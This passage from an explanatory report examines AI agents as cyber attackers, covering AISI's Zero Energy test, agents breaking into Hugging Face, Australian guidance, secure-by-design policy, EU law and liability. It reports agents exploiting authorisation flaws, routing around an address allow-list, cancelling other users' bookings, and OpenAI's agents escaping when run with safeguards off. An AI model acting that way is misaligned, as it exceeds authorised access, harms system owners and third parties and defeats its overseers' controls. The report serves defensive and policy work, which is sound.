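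The evidence from Hugging Face supports this view. Every remedy in the list of failures existed before language models did, and Delinea argues that a human intruder could have used the same authorisation gaps without an agent's speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also support it. Agents using that model, one of the two involved in July, ran code inside Hugging Face, but the model never got through Zero Energy. Thorough hardening apparently stopped it there, even with nobody watching.

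Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if there is one. This makes partial success at the basics much less valuable. When the approved-address list blocked one path at Hugging Face, the agents found another. The company itself stresses that an agent can test many paths and quickly replace the ones that fail.

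An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible ways in and has secured each so well that it has only a one in 1,000 chance of being open. A human tester who tries 20 of them finds an open one with a probability of

*1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%*

An agent that tries all 1,000 succeeds with a probability of

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The company is equally careful in both cases. To bring the agent's chance down to 2%, it would have to make each path about 50 times safer, which few organisations could manage. Zero Energy shows the same problem in practice. Its designers had expert help and months to work, but the new models still got in on the first attempt. Even good patching can't remove a flaw that nobody has reported, and OpenAI's agents found several such flaws.

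Much of the disagreement depends on what people count as the basics. If the term covers only prevention, such as patching and narrow permissions, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the basics no longer suffice against the newest models. If it also includes monitoring by people or programs with the authority to cut off an intruder, AISI's test provides little evidence, because it did not include such monitoring. OpenAI takes a middle position after its own incident. It still calls least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication vital, but it also wants several independent controls for each goal, and wants owners to regularly attack their own systems with agents to check that the controls work.

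The evidence so far suggests that familiar repairs to Hugging Face's weaknesses would have closed off the agents' easiest routes. But an owner should still plan for a capable agent to get past the first barrier, and set up the system to cut it off before it reaches the next. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

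How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on when such models become available without safeguards. AISI's 2025 evaluations found that freely downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they follow at a similar distance, anyone with enough hardware could run a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra sometime in 2027.

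## Who has to build the defences: software suppliers, small operators and the law

A gym that rents its booking software can do almost none of the hardening that went into Zero Energy. It can't read the supplier's code or add an ownership check to the cancel operation. The supplier can do both, and by updating its own servers it repairs the flaw for every gym at once. To use invented figures, if the repair takes a developer one day and costs $800, a supplier with 500 customers spends $1.60 per gym. A single gym couldn't buy the same protection except by changing supplier.

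The gym does control a few things. It decides who on its staff gets an administrator account, and can close the account when that person leaves. It can turn off features it doesn't use and avoid recording information it doesn't need, such as medical notes, so that an agent can't take it. It can also export its bookings every night, so that staff can restore a cancelled one even if the supplier keeps no record of it.

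### What a buyer can ask for and test

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* in July 2026, in separate versions for small, medium-sized and large organisations. The version for small businesses includes questions for whoever maintains their websites: whether vendors still support the software, how quickly patches are installed, whether unnecessary functions are turned off, and how fast the provider would notice a break-in, report it and restore a backup.

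These are sensible questions, but a supplier with the Melbourne gym's flaw could answer all of them well. A buyer should also ask whether the supplier automatically tests that one member can't read, change or cancel another member's booking, and whether the buyer may see the latest result. Other useful questions are whether the supplier can switch off one operation without taking down the rest, and how long it keeps logs of who changed which record.

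Larger buyers can ask suppliers for security measurements. More than 200 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence in August. In the opinion article *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), Rob Smith picks out three measures the letter endorses: coverage, speed of containment and whether fixes work. The letter sets no binding targets, so Smith wants buyers to put these measures in their supplier questionnaires. A single gym has little bargaining power, but a franchise or trade association could ask on behalf of hundreds of gyms.

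Testing the software is legally riskier than asking about it. Laws against unauthorised access differ between countries, but they generally depend on permission, and the supplier still owns the server even though the gym pays a subscription. Before trying the two-account test, the gym should get written permission that names the accounts, operations and dates, and preferably a test copy with invented records. Some suppliers give permission in advance through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which tells outsiders what they may test and where to report flaws. In July, CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up these programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

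### The Australian guidance compared

ASD gives small businesses a single list of actions and sorts the others by urgency.

| | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and exposure | Turn on automatic updates; turn off unneeded websites and features | Remove unneeded services and patch the rest rapidly (immediate) | List internet-facing services daily; patch flaws of every severity (immediate) |
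| Access control | No specific action | Give services minimum privileges; block unneeded connections (short-term) | The same, and verify that it works (short-term); zero trust principles (long-term) |
| Monitoring | Ask how quickly the provider would notice a break-in | Review logs promptly (short-term); use AI to help (medium-term) | Collect logs centrally, with automated triage and response (short-term); use AI to help (medium-term) |
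| Development | Scan any software the business writes | Use AI to find flaws in its own code (medium-term) | The same, before release and periodically afterwards (medium-term); Secure by Design practices (long-term) |

ASD's order of priorities suits an organisation that mostly runs other people's software, because patching is quick and closes flaws that attackers already know about. A company that writes its own booking API should instead start by searching its own code for flaws, which ASD lists as a medium-term step, because no vendor will send it a patch for a missing ownership check.

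None of the three versions specifically recommends checking whether a user may act on a particular record. The "minimum privileges" in the guidance apply to the account a service runs under, so a booking server could run under an account with very few privileges and still let any member cancel someone else's booking.

To address machine speed, ASD also recommends that the boards of large organisations tolerate more frequent brief outages from rapid patching, including the occasional bad patch. It recommends that automated responses be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". Pre-approval is more practical than the human approval that the Australian guidance of May called for, since an engineer can approve a rule in advance.

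ASD suggests that medium-sized and large organisations consider renting online software from reputable providers that patch it rapidly. For a business without technical staff, this is probably an improvement. But one missing check then exposes all of a provider's customers at once. The Melbourne gym was already relying on an outside supplier's software.

In August, the Australian Institute of Company Directors and ASD followed with guidance for company boards (AICD, 2026). According to the guidance, many small organisations may be unable to follow every step and should take account of their reliance on third-party software. It encourages boards to ask whether they can see how secure their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers are, though few small gyms could find this out.

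### Secure by design, mostly by choice

Software is secure by design if its makers build protection in from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote that this must become "standard practice – not an aspiration". Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, is addressed to business leaders and lists five actions: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. The agencies acknowledge that none of these is new. The statement creates no legal duties, and it mentions vendors directly only in its last paragraph.

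Australia's Information Security Manual has more force because government agencies must follow it. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reports that secure by design became a core principle of the manual shortly before the joint statement. The manual affects private suppliers mainly when they sell to government.

In the United States, CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 and persuaded between 250 and 300 companies to sign a voluntary pledge. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the pledge has seven parts, on subjects such as default passwords, multifactor authentication and patching. None deals specifically with authorisation checks, although one calls for reducing a whole class of flaw, and a company could choose authorisation flaws. The two officials who led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, according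 to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025).

The federal government has since given up some of its leverage as a buyer. In January 2026, the White House budget director ended the requirement that agencies get signed statements from software suppliers confirming that they followed secure development practices. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the statement, or for a list of a product's components, if they think the risk calls for it.

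Vought has a point, because the form was based on NIST's framework, which doesn't prescribe a test for missing ownership checks. But his memo doesn't require one either, and a supplier that dislikes one agency's questions may now find that another agency asks fewer.

CISA still supports the idea. Its review of flaws from fiscal years 2024 and 2025, published in August, attributes most compromises to criminals who scan for known flaws in badly written software. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Broken access control is one of the recurring problems. CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole types of flaw, but it has lost many of the people who might have persuaded them. In October,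 *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts. Zabierek and Lord now run the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit they launched on 9 November.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has instead imposed legal duties through the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages.

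The main duty already in effect is reporting, which began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware.
- A full notification is due within 72 hours.
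- A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

Article 69 extends the reporting duty to products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Small manufacturers have to report too, but Article 64 exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

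The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware, so a manufacturer that does no monitoring may have nothing to report. Article 3 defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. A user whose agent exploits a flaw just to book a pilates class may not count as a malicious actor. The manufacturer might still have to report the event as a severe incident if it affected important data or functions.

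Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' risks, and Annex I requires protection from unauthorised access, secure default settings and a record of relevant activity such as changes to data. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as the product is likely to be used, if that is shorter. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that manufacturers must test regularly throughout that period and review whether new threats call for new tests.

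Purely online services are largely outside the Act. In non-binding guidance from July 2026, the Commission distinguishes software that users run on their own devices from software they reach only over a network. For example, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a phone app is a product but a web application used only through a browser is not.

The Act covers a server as part of a product if the server processes data remotely, the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and the product would lose one of its functions without it. Suppose a supplier's members book only through its website. The Act does not cover the supplier's server, whether or not it checks ownership. If the supplier then releases a phone app whose "book" button depends on the same server, the Act probably covers the part of the server that the button uses. An agent could exploit a missing ownership check in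 either case.

### What operators owe their customers

Data-protection law covers much of what the Act leaves out, because it applies to personal information however the software reaches its users. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a gym that decides why and how to use its members' data is the controller, and a supplier that handles the data for it is normally a processor. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk. Article 28 lets the gym use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so even a gym that can't repair the software has a legal reason to ask the supplier about its security.

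A breach under the GDPR includes unauthorised alteration or loss of personal data as well as theft, so an agent that cancels a stranger's booking has probably caused a breach. The processor must tell the controller without undue delay. Under the regulation's original text, the controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller would rarely need to report one lost place in a class, but would need to report a leak of every member's health notes.

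NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, adds duties on access control, incident handling and reporting for organisations in listed sectors, most of them medium-sized or larger. It may cover a sizeable supplier of cloud software but would not normally cover an independent gym.

Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. It has long exempted most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, but not health service providers, which the country's privacy regulator says include gyms. Neither the Australian nor the European rule explicitly requires an ownership check on every request, but an operator would struggle to call its measures reasonable or appropriate if any member could change everyone else's records.

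### Who pays when an agent exploits a missing check

An agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe anyone compensation. The possible defendants are the user who gave it the task, the maker of the harness, the developer of the model, and the supplier or operator of the flawed software. More than one may be liable for the same event.

European law partly settles who has to build the defences. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in doesn't by itself prove that the data controller's security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because somebody else carried out the attack. The same should apply when the attacker is an AI agent.

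The EU's new product liability directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when customers only rent it online, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without requiring proof of negligence. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive covers injury, property damage and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a displaced gym member would probably get no compensation under it.

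Criminal law deals mainly with the user. Offences of unauthorised access generally require intent or knowledge. A user who asks for a booking without knowing that the agent will bypass a rule may well have committed no offence, but one who reads that the agent has found a flaw and tells it to continue is at much greater risk of criminal liability. The appeals court's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity also focuses on the user, but that ruling was preliminary and concerned agents shopping in their own users' accounts.

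How to divide the losses when an errand goes wrong is mostly a matter of opinion. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that responsibility belongs with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, and they think that is the software maker. Their argument is about insecure software in general, not agents, but it closely fits the gym's flaw, because the supplier knew the rule and controlled the server, while the model's developer has no way of knowing who owns reservation 4182.

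One objection to making software suppliers bear the whole cost is that a missing access control doesn't give anyone permission to enter. It would also give users less reason to supervise their agents, and harness makers less reason to require approval before an agent changes a live record. Model developers also know from their own tests that models try to bypass barriers, and a change to one model reaches everyone who uses it. However, a harness may be free software written by volunteers, who can't control which model somebody connects to it.

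The fairest way to divide the losses probably depends on what failed. If the server let one member change another's booking, the supplier should bear most of the cost, because it could have prevented the harm most cheaply and for every agent at once. If the agent cancelled its own user's class by mistake, the server could not have detected the error, so the user or the agent's maker should bear the loss. When a laboratory runs agents with their safeguards off and they escape, as OpenAI's did, the laboratory has more reason to pay than anyone else, even if the victim's own security was poor. Courts may divide the losses differently, and contracts often will before a court is involved, since many software suppliers cap what they owe a customer at a few months' fees.

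Any claim will also need the harness's record of what the user asked for and the server's log of what the software allowed. A gym that expects a dispute should ask its supplier to preserve the log at once, before it is routinely deleted.
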